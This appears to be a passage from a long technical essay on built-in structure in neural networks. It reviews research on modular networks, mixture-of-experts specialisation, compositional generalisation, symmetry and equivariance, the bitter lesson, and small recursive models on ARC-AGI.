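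| After 25,000 generations | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right pixels in separate modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Typical share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. Many non-modular networks also solved the problem perfectly, so selecting only for correct answers did not favour modular ones. But among the perfect networks, those with the least wiring were modular.

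The researchers then changed the task from "both sides" to "either side". Networks that had evolved with a connection cost typically needed three generations to solve the new task perfectly, compared with 65 for the others. When the task changed from "either side" to "both sides", the figures were 12 and 222.5. The networks were evaluated on all 256 possible images in every generation, so the experiment measured how quickly modular networks adapt, not how many examples they need to predict new inputs. The connection cost, a form of regularisation, also made networks more modular on a task that had no separate parts because it required all eight pixels at once, although less so than on the task with two halves.

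### Noise that separates the inputs

Qian and colleagues obtained modules with ordinary gradient descent by adding noise inside the network. Their task had four inputs and four outputs, with each output depending on a single input. An ordinary network can solve it by mixing the inputs in its early layers and separating them again later. The unwanted contributions then cancel exactly, so the mixing doesn't increase the error.

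Only some forms of noise disrupt that cancellation. The networks separated into four modules when the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons, but stayed mixed when every unit received noise of the same size. The networks also had to be nonlinear to separate. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but increased the error, so the researchers had to balance the two.

They replaced the noise with an equivalent penalty, which multiplies each unit's squared activity by the squares of its outgoing weights and adds up the results. Noise of constant size corresponds to the usual penalty on squared weights, which stays the same when the inputs are mixed and so doesn't favour keeping them apart. Training with the new penalty produced modules without any added noise.

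This method did not reduce the amount of data needed to find the modules. As the researchers increased the number of inputs D, the number of examples at which modules appeared grew exponentially. The learner has to discover that each output ignores all the other inputs, and for that it needs sets of nearby examples that differ in every direction. If one input alone takes about m examples, Qian and colleagues estimate a total of roughly

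D × mᴰ

With m = 10 and four inputs, that is 40,000 examples. A learner given the modules in advance can fit all four functions from the same set of about ten examples.

The lamp's learner needed only 190 extra examples when it didn't know the boxes, because it considered only rules with four separate boxes. A network with the noise penalty can still learn any function, so it needs evidence against all the alternatives. Assuming that modules exist can therefore save a learner a lot of data, even if it doesn't know what they are.

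### Learning the wiring during training

Zhou and colleagues tried a stronger preference for modules by giving every unit a position in three-dimensional space and allowing it to connect only to units in the next layer within a fixed distance. Training adjusted the positions as well as the weights. If strengthening a connection would reduce the error, the two units moved closer together, and if weakening it would help, they moved apart until the connection disappeared.

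The test functions had eight inputs, and most consisted of hidden two-input pieces. The table shows how much the learned wiring reduced the average error across training sets of 512 to 32,768 examples, compared with ordinary networks.

| Hidden structure | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| Four separate pairs of inputs | 56% |
| A tree, in which pairs feed into further pairs | 20% |
| Pieces whose outputs several later pieces use | 34% |
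| 32 structures drawn at random | 27% |

On these tasks, networks with a fixed random set of connections missing did worse than networks that learned their wiring, so which connections are removed matters. Networks that started with the true wiring did better still. On the tree, learning the wiring closed about half of the gap between ordinary networks and those that started with the true wiring.

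Ordinary networks predicted better than the learned wiring when a single function needed all eight inputs. When Zhou and colleagues added 24 irrelevant inputs, the learned wiring predicted better, apparently because it could disconnect them. It also beat ordinary networks on 16 of 17 simulated tasks in control, navigation and handling objects. Its advantage over all the methods they compared was least reliable for bodies with many coupled joints and for tasks in which a robot moves objects, where most of the variables affect one another.

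## Do learned modules specialise, and can scale replace them?

When training decides how to divide the work among built-in modules, the modules seldom specialise fully. Networks without built-in modules can also learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts (*compositional generalisation*), but only if their training data contain the parts in enough different combinations. This matters because the largest savings in the previous section came from models whose modules already matched the task, and designers rarely know a real task's sub-problems well enough to build such modules.

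### Leaving the division of labour to training

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built tasks in which they knew the correct division of labour. In the simplest one, each example has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that identifies which of several rules applies. The correct output is

y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. One rule might add the numbers and another subtract them. Other tasks used rules suited to attention layers or to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The researchers compared four kinds of model.

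| Model | Structure | What sets each module's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | One large network | Has no modules |
| Modular | One module per rule | Each module's confidence, based on the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | One module per rule | A learned function of the rule label alone |
| GT-Modular | One module per rule | The researchers, who give each rule its own module |

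Learned modules can fail by *collapse*, when some of them do nothing and others do several jobs. Suppose there are four equally common rules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles two, and module 3 never contributes. The worst-case collapse score is

1 − (number of rules) × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

which is 1 here, the worst possible value. Modules can also fail to specialise without any collapse. If all four contributed equally to every rule, the collapse score would be a perfect 0, but knowing which module was active would reveal nothing about the rule. Mittal and colleagues therefore also measured how much the active module reveals about the rule, on a scale from 0 (everything) to 1 (nothing). The collapsed example scores 0.25, because the module reveals 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule.

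They trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The perfectly specialised model usually did best, and its lead was substantial when there were many rules. With only a few rules, the monolithic network often did as well and sometimes better. Modular networks that had to learn which module should handle which rule beat the monolithic one only by a small margin. Their collapse and poor specialisation worsened as the number of rules increased. Selecting the module from the rule label alone reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

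Counting suggests why specialisation is harder with many rules. If there were as many modules as rules and each rule settled on a module at random, the chance of every module ending up with exactly one rule would be 50% with two rules, 9% with four and 0.2% with eight. Training is not random, but the number of bad assignments it has to avoid grows quickly with the number of rules.

The networks saw new examples at every training step, so the experiment shows the solutions that training reaches with unlimited data, not how many fewer examples a modular design needs. Mittal and colleagues also used the same generic training settings throughout, and better tuning might narrow the gaps.

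### Learning addition twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules in networks that were not designed to have them. They trained a network, froze its weights and then learned a *mask*, which keeps or removes each weight. The mask had to preserve performance on one sub-task while keeping as few weights as possible, so the remaining weights show which part of the network does that sub-task. The researchers looked for specialisation (different weights for different functions) and reuse (the same weights wherever the same function occurs).

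A network that could either add or multiply two numbers, giving the last two digits of the answer, showed some specialisation. The two operations shared fewer weights in its middle layers than at its inputs and outputs.

The researchers found almost no reuse. In another task, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. The network could have used one copy of addition for both sums, and they fed in one pair at a time to make this sharing possible.

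| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |

Chance accuracy is 1%, since there are 100 possible answers. The network had learned addition separately for each sum, so examples of one did little to improve the other. Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary layers change information as they pass it on, making it hard for two different inputs to reach a shared part in the same form.

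Csordás and colleagues then tested networks on SCAN, a language data set that pairs commands such as "jump twice" with actions such as "JUMP JUMP". They trained the networks on the full range of commands, then learned masks from a restricted set in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The masked networks did badly on the missing combinations, although the restricted set contained examples of all the rules. In one network, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. They conclude that the networks had stored separate weights for particular combinations. The evidence is indirect, because the mask was learned from the restricted data and could have picked out a shortcut in a network that also contained the general rule.

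### Modules for damaged images

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested how much a correct division of labour helps with new combinations. They altered images in six ways: changing the contrast, blurring, adding noise, inverting the colours, rotating and swirling. They trained networks on clean images and images with one alteration, then had them classify images with two to six alterations at once. They tested 160 of the 1,950 possible ordered combinations.

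They compared ordinary training with two alternatives, a method that trains a network to respond the same way to every version of an image and a modular network. The modular network had one module for each alteration, trained to undo that alteration's effect inside the network. For an image both blurred and inverted, it applied the blur and inversion modules in turn.

The modular network had the highest average accuracy on handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces in every case except faces with two alterations, where it came a close second. Encouraging the same response to every version of an image worked only slightly better than ordinary training. The ordinary networks did far better than chance with two alterations but rarely better than chance with five or six.

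The comparison favours the modular network, because the researchers gave only that network information about which alterations each test image had. Results also varied a lot with the random starting point, mainly because the method sometimes put a module in an unsuitable layer. With a different start, the modular network did much worse on faces.

### Experts in large language models

Many large language models now contain parts called *experts*. In an ordinary model, each layer passes every token through the same feed-forward network. A *mixture-of-experts* layer has several such networks, typically between 8 and 128, and a *router* that scores them for each token and uses only the highest-scoring few. The layer's output is

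y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the router's weight for it, and the sum covers only the selected experts.

The main reason to use this design is to reduce computation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such models can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters on each input. A model with 100 billion weights that uses 10% of them needs roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion. This saving does not require the experts to specialise in recognisable subjects.

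Without a penalty for uneven use, routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts, the same collapse that Mittal and colleagues measured. Designers usually add such a penalty, but even use does not guarantee specialisation, as the example of four equally active modules showed. Lasy and colleagues argue that the penalty can work against specialisation, because when a training batch is mostly medical text, the router has to spread medical tokens over all the experts. This argument is weaker for models such as OLMoE, which trained on batches of four million tokens.

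Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert in two open models has one subject. For each expert, they found the 20 internal features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so a typical expert handles many narrow, mostly unrelated topics, though they are slightly more related than chance would produce. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference because the topics seldom occur together.

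Other researchers do find that some experts favour particular subjects. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) notes that early studies of multilingual models reported experts that favoured certain languages, while later work on general models found only a weak match between routing and human subject categories. It also describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that, for every subject and layer it examined, some experts held more than their share of the neurons selective for that subject. Routing alone could not account for all of this selectivity, so some of the specialisation happens within experts. By the definition in the previous section, an expert is only partly a module, because it has its own parameters but does not handle one sub-problem.

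### Joining models trained separately

A designer can avoid the difficulty of learning a division of labour by training each specialist on its own subject. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, analyse specialists that are frozen after training and then combined by a small network called a gate:

π(x) = Σₖ g(x, k)·πₖ(x)

Here πₖ(x) is the probability that specialist k gives to a text sequence x, and g(x, k) is the gate's weight for that specialist. The gate learns to perform well on the least favourable mixture of subjects, so nobody has to guess in advance how much of users' text will come from each subject.

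Their bound on the generalisation gap depends mainly on the capacity of the gate, not on that of the much larger specialists, because the specialists are frozen and the learner chooses only among gates. As in classical learning theory, simplicity here is a property of the model class. The bound does not count the data needed to train the specialists, and it requires the gate to be trained on separate examples.

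Cortes and colleagues also argue that a single model incurs a penalty when its subjects differ, because it has to spread its probability over all of them. This penalty is small for long texts. With three equally common subjects, it totals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, however long the sequence is.

In their experiments, the specialists trained on Wikipedia articles, computer code and educational web pages. Three specialists with about 1.6 billion weights each, combined by the gate, had a loss of 4.73 per token, compared with 4.83 for a single model of 4.9 billion weights. The difference is about 0.14 bits per token, which adds up to more than the theoretical penalty after 12 tokens. Most of it must therefore have another cause, and Cortes and colleagues point to the difficulty of training one set of weights on conflicting material. Both models also predicted poorly, since a loss of 4.7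 means that the correct token typically received a probability below 1%. The advantage may therefore not carry over to well-trained language models.

In a smaller experiment, one subject consisted of sequences that count up by one, and the other of sequences that count down. The gated model, with its separate specialists, beat a larger single model retrained on the exact test mixture when the two subjects were about equally common, but lost to it when one subject dominated.

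*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing general models with "societies" of small specialists, coordinated by another small model. It cites Boopathy and colleagues' finding that modular models can learn from fewer training samples, but those savings depended on a design that matched the task.

### Can a large ordinary network do without modules?

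Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, argue that built-in modules are not always necessary. Each of their tasks was a small network with weights equal to the sum of a few weight matrices, or modules, chosen from a fixed set. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32. They trained an ordinary network to reproduce the small network's output, given its input and a description of the task, then tested it on combinations of modules it had not seen in training.

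Performance on these new combinations improved as the number of training tasks grew, and the number needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With enough data, larger networks also did better, although they had more capacity to memorise. The result held for six ways of describing the task, including written instructions and worked examples. With 16 modules used three at a time, the predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs in every case.

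Redhardt and colleagues explain this by the simplicity of the general solution, measured in neurons. They prove that an ordinary network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising needs capacity that grows with the number of combinations. As the number of tasks grows, the general solution therefore becomes much simpler than memorising. They have not proved that gradient descent will find it, but they point to the bias towards simple functions seen in other experiments.

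They could also identify which modules a task used by taking a weighted sum of the signals inside the successful networks. Csordás and colleagues found that networks duplicated a function in separate weights. The two findings are compatible, because a network can represent the parts of a task separately without having a reusable set of weights for each part.

Scale alone was not enough. The networks generalised poorly when some modules were missing from training or very rare, and they also failed when the modules formed groups that never mixed. Suppose the correct answer for a coloured shape is a value for its colour plus a value for its shape. In training, red and blue appear only with circles and squares, while green and yellow appear only with triangles and stars. Adding 1 to the values for red and blue and subtracting 1 from those for circles and squares leaves every training answer unchanged,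 but raises the prediction for a red triangle by 1. More examples of the same combinations can't show which values are correct.

### More images or more combinations?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained image networks to identify two attributes, such as colour and shape, and tested them on pairs of values that had not appeared together in training. Even with four times as many training images, accuracy was 60–80% lower on unseen pairs than on familiar ones.

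In that experiment, each attribute had three values and each value appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a circle, every blue one a square and every green one a triangle, a model can get every shape label right in training by using colour alone. This is an extreme case of the groups that never mix. Redhardt and colleagues prove for their own tasks that no learner can be guaranteed to generalise from such data.

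The two papers also differ in the kind of data they add. Uselis and colleagues added more images of the same combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations. When Uselis and colleagues increased the variety instead, performance on unseen pairs improved too.

| Share of combinations seen in training | What the networks learned |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Unreliable features, with chance-level accuracy on unseen pairs |
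| 25–75% | Features that identify each attribute, with 60–80% accuracy on unseen pairs |
| More than 75% | Separate, additive features for each attribute, with over 90% accuracy on most data sets |

These figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the unseen pairs themselves to decide which version of each network to keep.

Studies disagree about how much variety is enough. Redhardt and colleagues found that the share of tasks needed in training shrinks as the number of possible tasks grows, while the image networks needed most of the combinations. This may be partly because Redhardt's networks received a complete description of the task, whereas the image networks had to separate colour from shape by themselves. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two combinations per value are enough if a network already represents each attribute as a separate, additive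 feature, so the difficulty is in learning such features.

Training on a huge general data set partly helps models handle new combinations. CLIP and DINOv2, two large image models, exceeded 90% accuracy on certain attributes after seeing only two combinations per value, but neither did so on every attribute. Even LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, lacks most pairings of common adjectives and nouns, such as "melted apple".

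Later tests of model size gave mixed results. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no noticeable gain on new combinations in visual puzzles when networks grew from 1 million to 25 million weights. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), larger models were consistently better at combining known relations but not at analogies, which the widest models learned less easily than medium-sized ones. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) concludes that the amount of data needed for tasks with two linked steps depends mainly on the structure of the data, not on the model's size or design.

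A network's design can still reduce the variety of training data it needs. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers, the design behind most language models, needed fewer training tasks than plain networks. For images, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that networks built to represent attributes separately improved average accuracy on new combinations of attributes by 23.43% over ordinary networks, with only 6.4–16% more parameters.

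## How much structure should a designer build in?

A designer should build in structure that certainly matches the task, and make any less certain structure a preference that the training data can override. Modular structure rarely matches a real task exactly. Symmetries illustrate the choice more clearly, because a designer sometimes knows that a symmetry is exact. Each built-in restriction makes the model class smaller, which is the sense of simplicity used here.

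### What a restriction saves and costs

The excess error of a learned model has two parts:

excess error = (best model in the class − best possible model) + (learned model − best model in the class)

where each name stands for that model's true error. The left-hand part is bias, which sets a floor under the error however much data there is. The right-hand part is variance, which is usually smaller for a smaller class.

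In least-squares regression with noise variance 1, each adjustable coefficient adds about 1/n to the excess error after n examples. A restricted model with 10 coefficients therefore has an excess error of about b + 10/n, where b is the error that remains however many examples it is trained on. A flexible model with 1,000 coefficients, for which b is zero, has an excess error of about 1,000/n, so it predicts better once n exceeds about 990/b.

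| Floor of the restricted model | Examples at which the flexible model overtakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 0.001 | 990,000 |
| 0.01 | 99,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 |

If the restriction matches the task exactly, the flexible model never predicts as well as the restricted one, although the difference is only about 0.001 after a million examples. This calculation assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. If the distribution shifts, a matching restriction can help far more.

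### When position matters

Suppose a network has to find bruises on mangoes in images of 32 by 32 pixels. A layer that computes 900 outputs, each from all 1,024 pixels, has 921,600 weights. If each output uses only a patch of three by three pixels, the layer has 8,100 weights. A *convolutional* layer also uses the same nine weights for every patch, so it has nine in total.

This sharing makes the layer *equivariant* to shifts, which means that moving the image moves the output by the same amount:

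f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where x is the image and g is the shift. If the network then averages the outputs over all positions, its answer becomes *invariant*, meaning that a shift doesn't change it at all.

Invariance to position suits bruise detection because a bruise looks the same anywhere on the belt. If every mango in the training images lies on the left, a network with separate weights for each position learns nothing about detecting bruises on the right. A convolutional network still finds them there because it applies the same nine weights at every position.

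Now suppose mangoes in the left lane go to shops, those in the right lane go to a juice factory, and the network has to predict the destination. An invariant network gives the same answer for a mango in either lane, so if the lanes are equally busy, it is wrong half the time, however many images it learns from. This happens because the averaging loses the mango's position, which the convolutional layer's outputs still contain. A designer can keep that layer and let the last step use position.

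By the same reasoning, if any input and its transformed copy are equally common, and their correct labels differ in a fraction d of such pairs, an invariant classifier has a true error of at least d/2.

A symmetry that looks exact may not hold for the labels. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) give an example in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, from a task where networks had to trace the shortest path through a maze. To get more training data, earlier researchers had rotated and reflected each maze together with its path. But a maze can have several shortest paths, and the labelling program chose between them by a fixed rule. If the rule were to go right before down, reflecting a maze across its diagonal would turn "right, then down" into "down, then right", which the program would not have chosen. Training on these copies cut a network's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. When Glass and colleagues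 recomputed the path for every transformed maze, a version of the network with an improved training recipe reached 94.5%.

Building in even a correct symmetry can reduce accuracy on familiar inputs. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes networks that learn to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. A version equivariant to changes of scale generalised better to modified problems but did somewhat worse on the family of problems it had trained on. The non-equivariant version had probably learned the typical scale of that family, which helped until the scale changed.

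### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A *vision transformer* cuts an image into patches and lets every patch influence every other from the first layer. It has to learn from data that neighbouring patches usually matter more, while a convolutional network has that assumption built in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the two in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), using training sets of different sizes.

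| Training images | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | Transformers a few percentage points behind convolutional networks of similar size |
| 14 million | About level |
| 300 million | Transformers slightly ahead |

The largest transformer tested was trained on 300 million images and then further on ImageNet, where it scored 88.55%, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network. It also used about a quarter of the computation. As in the table of floors above, the more flexible class overtook the other once it had enough data.

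Later work weakened both halves of this conclusion. Touvron and colleagues reached 83.1% accuracy in 2020 with a transformer trained on ImageNet alone, mainly by altering the training images heavily and improving the training recipe. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and found that they matched transformers given similar amounts of computation. If convolution puts a floor on error in this task, the floor is too low to have shown up at that scale. The original 2020 comparison had also varied model size and training recipe along with structure.

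### Does exact symmetry still pay at scale?

Photographs are only roughly symmetric, since the sky is usually at the top. The motion of rigid objects is a cleaner test, because rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct answer in exactly the same way. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to take the positions of moving, colliding objects at two moments and predict their positions at the next. They compared an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections.

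Both improved along a power law as the computation C used for training grew. The best achievable errors were about

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network had about half the error of an ordinary transformer at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, even with practically unlimited data. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. In practice, the advantage may be much smaller, because training times differed by up to ten times between networks with the same operation count, and the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently.

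The fitted curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but this prediction is weak. The exponents are similar enough that the gap could just as well stay constant, and the largest budget tested was about a million times smaller than the budgets of the largest language models at the time.

The equivariant network's lead was larger when data was limited. The ordinary network closed this gap through *augmentation*, which means training on randomly rotated, shifted or reflected copies of the examples, but it needed thousands of passes through the data. Augmentation made no difference when there was enough data to use each example only once. It therefore makes up for limited data but doesn't remove the extra computation the ordinary network needs.

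Augmentation also doesn't always teach the symmetry. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) resized individual objects in images and tested networks that outline them. Augmentation helped, but the outlines still didn't reliably scale with the objects, even when training also penalised inconsistency. Bigger networks don't necessarily learn symmetries on their own either. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that larger pretrained networks generally did worse on one of its two measures of equivariance.

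Results differ between fields. Brehmer and colleagues note that equivariant designs gave no benefit in prominent systems for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, which used augmentation instead. But *Scaling Laws and Symmetry* (2025), a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms, reports that the advantage of equivariant designs grew with scale. So building in a symmetry can still help when data and computation are plentiful, but a designer can't assume that it will.

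### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in structure is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from 2019 by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, over longer periods than a typical research project lasts.
2. Building human knowledge of a field into a system improves results at first.
3. Systems built this way later stop improving, and their design makes it harder to use more computation.
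4. General methods, mainly search and learning, keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton argues that researchers should put their effort into general methods. His evidence comes from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he says systems built around human expertise lost to ones that used far more computation.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which implies that building in human knowledge usually sets a floor on error. That is plausible for rules about good chess positions, which are approximations with many exceptions. It is false for the symmetry of a physical simulation, where the floor is zero and Brehmer's equivariant network kept improving at about the same rate as the ordinary one. The history of chess therefore gives little reason to leave out a symmetry that a designer knows to be exact.

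Some critics reply that computation is not always plentiful. Belova and colleagues argue that running models has replaced training them as AI's main use of energy, and that models which reason at length use far more computation per question. They also note that many organisations hold small collections of high-quality documents that are not on the open web. Sutton's argument is about the long run, so these points don't refute it, but a designer who has to ship a model for a phone this year can reasonably give it less weight.

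Another reply, made by the machine-learning researcher Max Welling in 2019, is that some inputs can't be sampled. A program can play Go against itself without limit because the rules give a perfect simulator, but nobody can collect every rare situation a self-driving car might meet. More computation doesn't help the network whose training examples all had mangoes on the left of the belt. This reply becomes weaker as simulators improve.

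Successful general methods have built-in structure too. Sutton says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people designed convolution to handle shifted images. Vision transformers also apply the same weights to every patch of an image. In Brehmer's experiment, even the ordinary transformer treated the parts of a scene as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved its predictions substantially. The practical disagreement is about which structure to keep, and the history Sutton describes is a good reason to prefer a few general restrictions to many specific ones.

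### Small networks that solve puzzles

ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests learning from very few examples. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is a harder version.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and only two layers. The model keeps a draft answer to a puzzle and a set of working notes. The two layers update the notes six times, using the puzzle, the draft and the notes, and then update the draft. The model repeats this cycle three times per improvement step, for up to 16 steps, so it applies the same two layers up to 336 times. It shares weights across the steps of a calculation, much as a convolutional layer shares them across positions.

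It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 21.0% and 0% for a network with 27 million weights that answered in one go. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and halved the repetitions to keep the computation similar, accuracy on very hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. Both versions learned from 1,000 puzzles and shuffled copies of them.

How well the structure matched the task also mattered. One version of the model has a fixed weight for each pair of grid cells, while the other uses attention, which calculates how much one cell should influence another based on their contents.

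| Version | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight for each pair of cells | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| Attention | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

In Sudoku, the same pairs of cells always constrain each other, so fixed weights suit the rules. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells and 6,561 ordered pairs. A 30 by 30 maze has 810,000 ordered pairs, and the walls differ from one maze to the next. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that fixed weights give the network too much capacity on grids this large.

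Critics think recursion explains less of the ARC results than it seems to. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, analysed the model's larger predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five percentage points of it. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, as going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

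The model also trained on the example pairs from the test tasks, though not on the test answers. When the analysts removed all other tasks from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. As input, the model receives a grid and a code identifying the task, but not the task's examples, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without further training.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found the same dependence in a public version of the Tiny Recursive Model. Replacing the identifying codes with wrong ones reduced accuracy from 40% to zero. The model normally answers 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes a vote. With a single attempt, it scored 29.25%. It scored 38.25% after its first refinement step and 40.5% after its last. Refinement may therefore matter mostly during training, which agrees with ARC Prize's finding for the earlier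 model.

Other small systems reached similar scores without this design. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and scored 44% and 7%. This transformer also learned from the test tasks' own example pairs. This suggests that much of the result comes from the training procedure and the altered copies, which encode the designer's belief that colours and orientation rarely matter.

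Recursion still seems to need some restriction. Glass and colleagues simplified the Tiny Recursive Model to a single set of signals. Without further changes, it solved 99.3% of its training Sudokus but only 55.0% of new ones. When they made each signal a running average of the network's outputs, with some signals changing faster than others, and took the answer only from the slow ones, the model solved 95.6% of its training Sudokus and 91.2% of new ones.

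The small networks remain far behind the best systems of late 2026.

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Simplified version by Glass and colleagues (2026) | About 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Network trained from scratch (2026) | 76 million | – | 35.7% |
| Frieder's system (2026) | 176 billion before compression | – | 87.2% |
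| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not public | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6.2 | Not public | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The scores of the last two systems come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 76-million-weight network. The test sets differ, so small differences in score mean little. The systems also learned differently, since the Tiny Recursive Model started from random weights and learned from about a thousand tasks, while the large models had already learned from enormous amounts of other data.

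The large gap favours Sutton, but the top systems still depend on careful design. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a general language model whose agents write, test and revise programs for each puzzle. He credits many complementary choices, not any single component. Faisal reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the standard software. The structure in these systems is in the procedure around the model rather than in its weights.

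Built-in knowledge can still greatly reduce the computation needed. Case and Danger wrote a solver with no neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It searches for short programs that compress a task's examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, more than the Tiny Recursive Model, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

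### What a designer can check beforehand

A designer can test a symmetry before training by transforming a sample of inputs, having the original source label the copies, and counting how often the labels fail to match. The maze researchers would have found their mistake by running the path-finding program on a few rotated mazes. For an invariant classifier, half the share of mismatches estimates the lowest error rate it can reach. A structure that rests only on expert opinion, like Domingos's medical constraints, needs checking against cases the expert has not seen.

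How high a floor is acceptable depends on the amount of data. In the regression example, a floor of 0.01 is worth accepting with 10,000 examples but not with a million. A designer can estimate the crossover by training both versions on growing portions of the data and extending the two learning curves, although the curves may bend beyond the measured range.

The designer also needs to consider how the inputs in use will differ from the training data. Held-out examples from the same source may even favour the wrong design, as they would have for the sampling networks that learned the typical scale. A test set that changes the scale, position or lighting can show whether the structure still holds for inputs the training data don't cover.

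When these checks leave doubt, the designer can often turn the restriction into a preference, the soft inductive bias that Wilson recommends. Suppose the lamps over the two lanes may differ, and the learner has to estimate the difference d in brightness from n noisy measurements xᵢ. It could assume that d is zero, take the average of the measurements, or minimise

Σᵢ(xᵢ − d)² + 1,000d²

which prefers zero but lets the data overrule it. If the true difference is 0.1 and the noise has an average squared size of 1, the expected squared errors are these:

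| Measurements | Assume no difference | Plain average | Preference for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 |
| 100,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The preference avoids both the large errors of the plain average when measurements are few and the permanent error of assuming no difference, though it is not the best choice in every row. With no measurements, it gives the same answer as the restriction.

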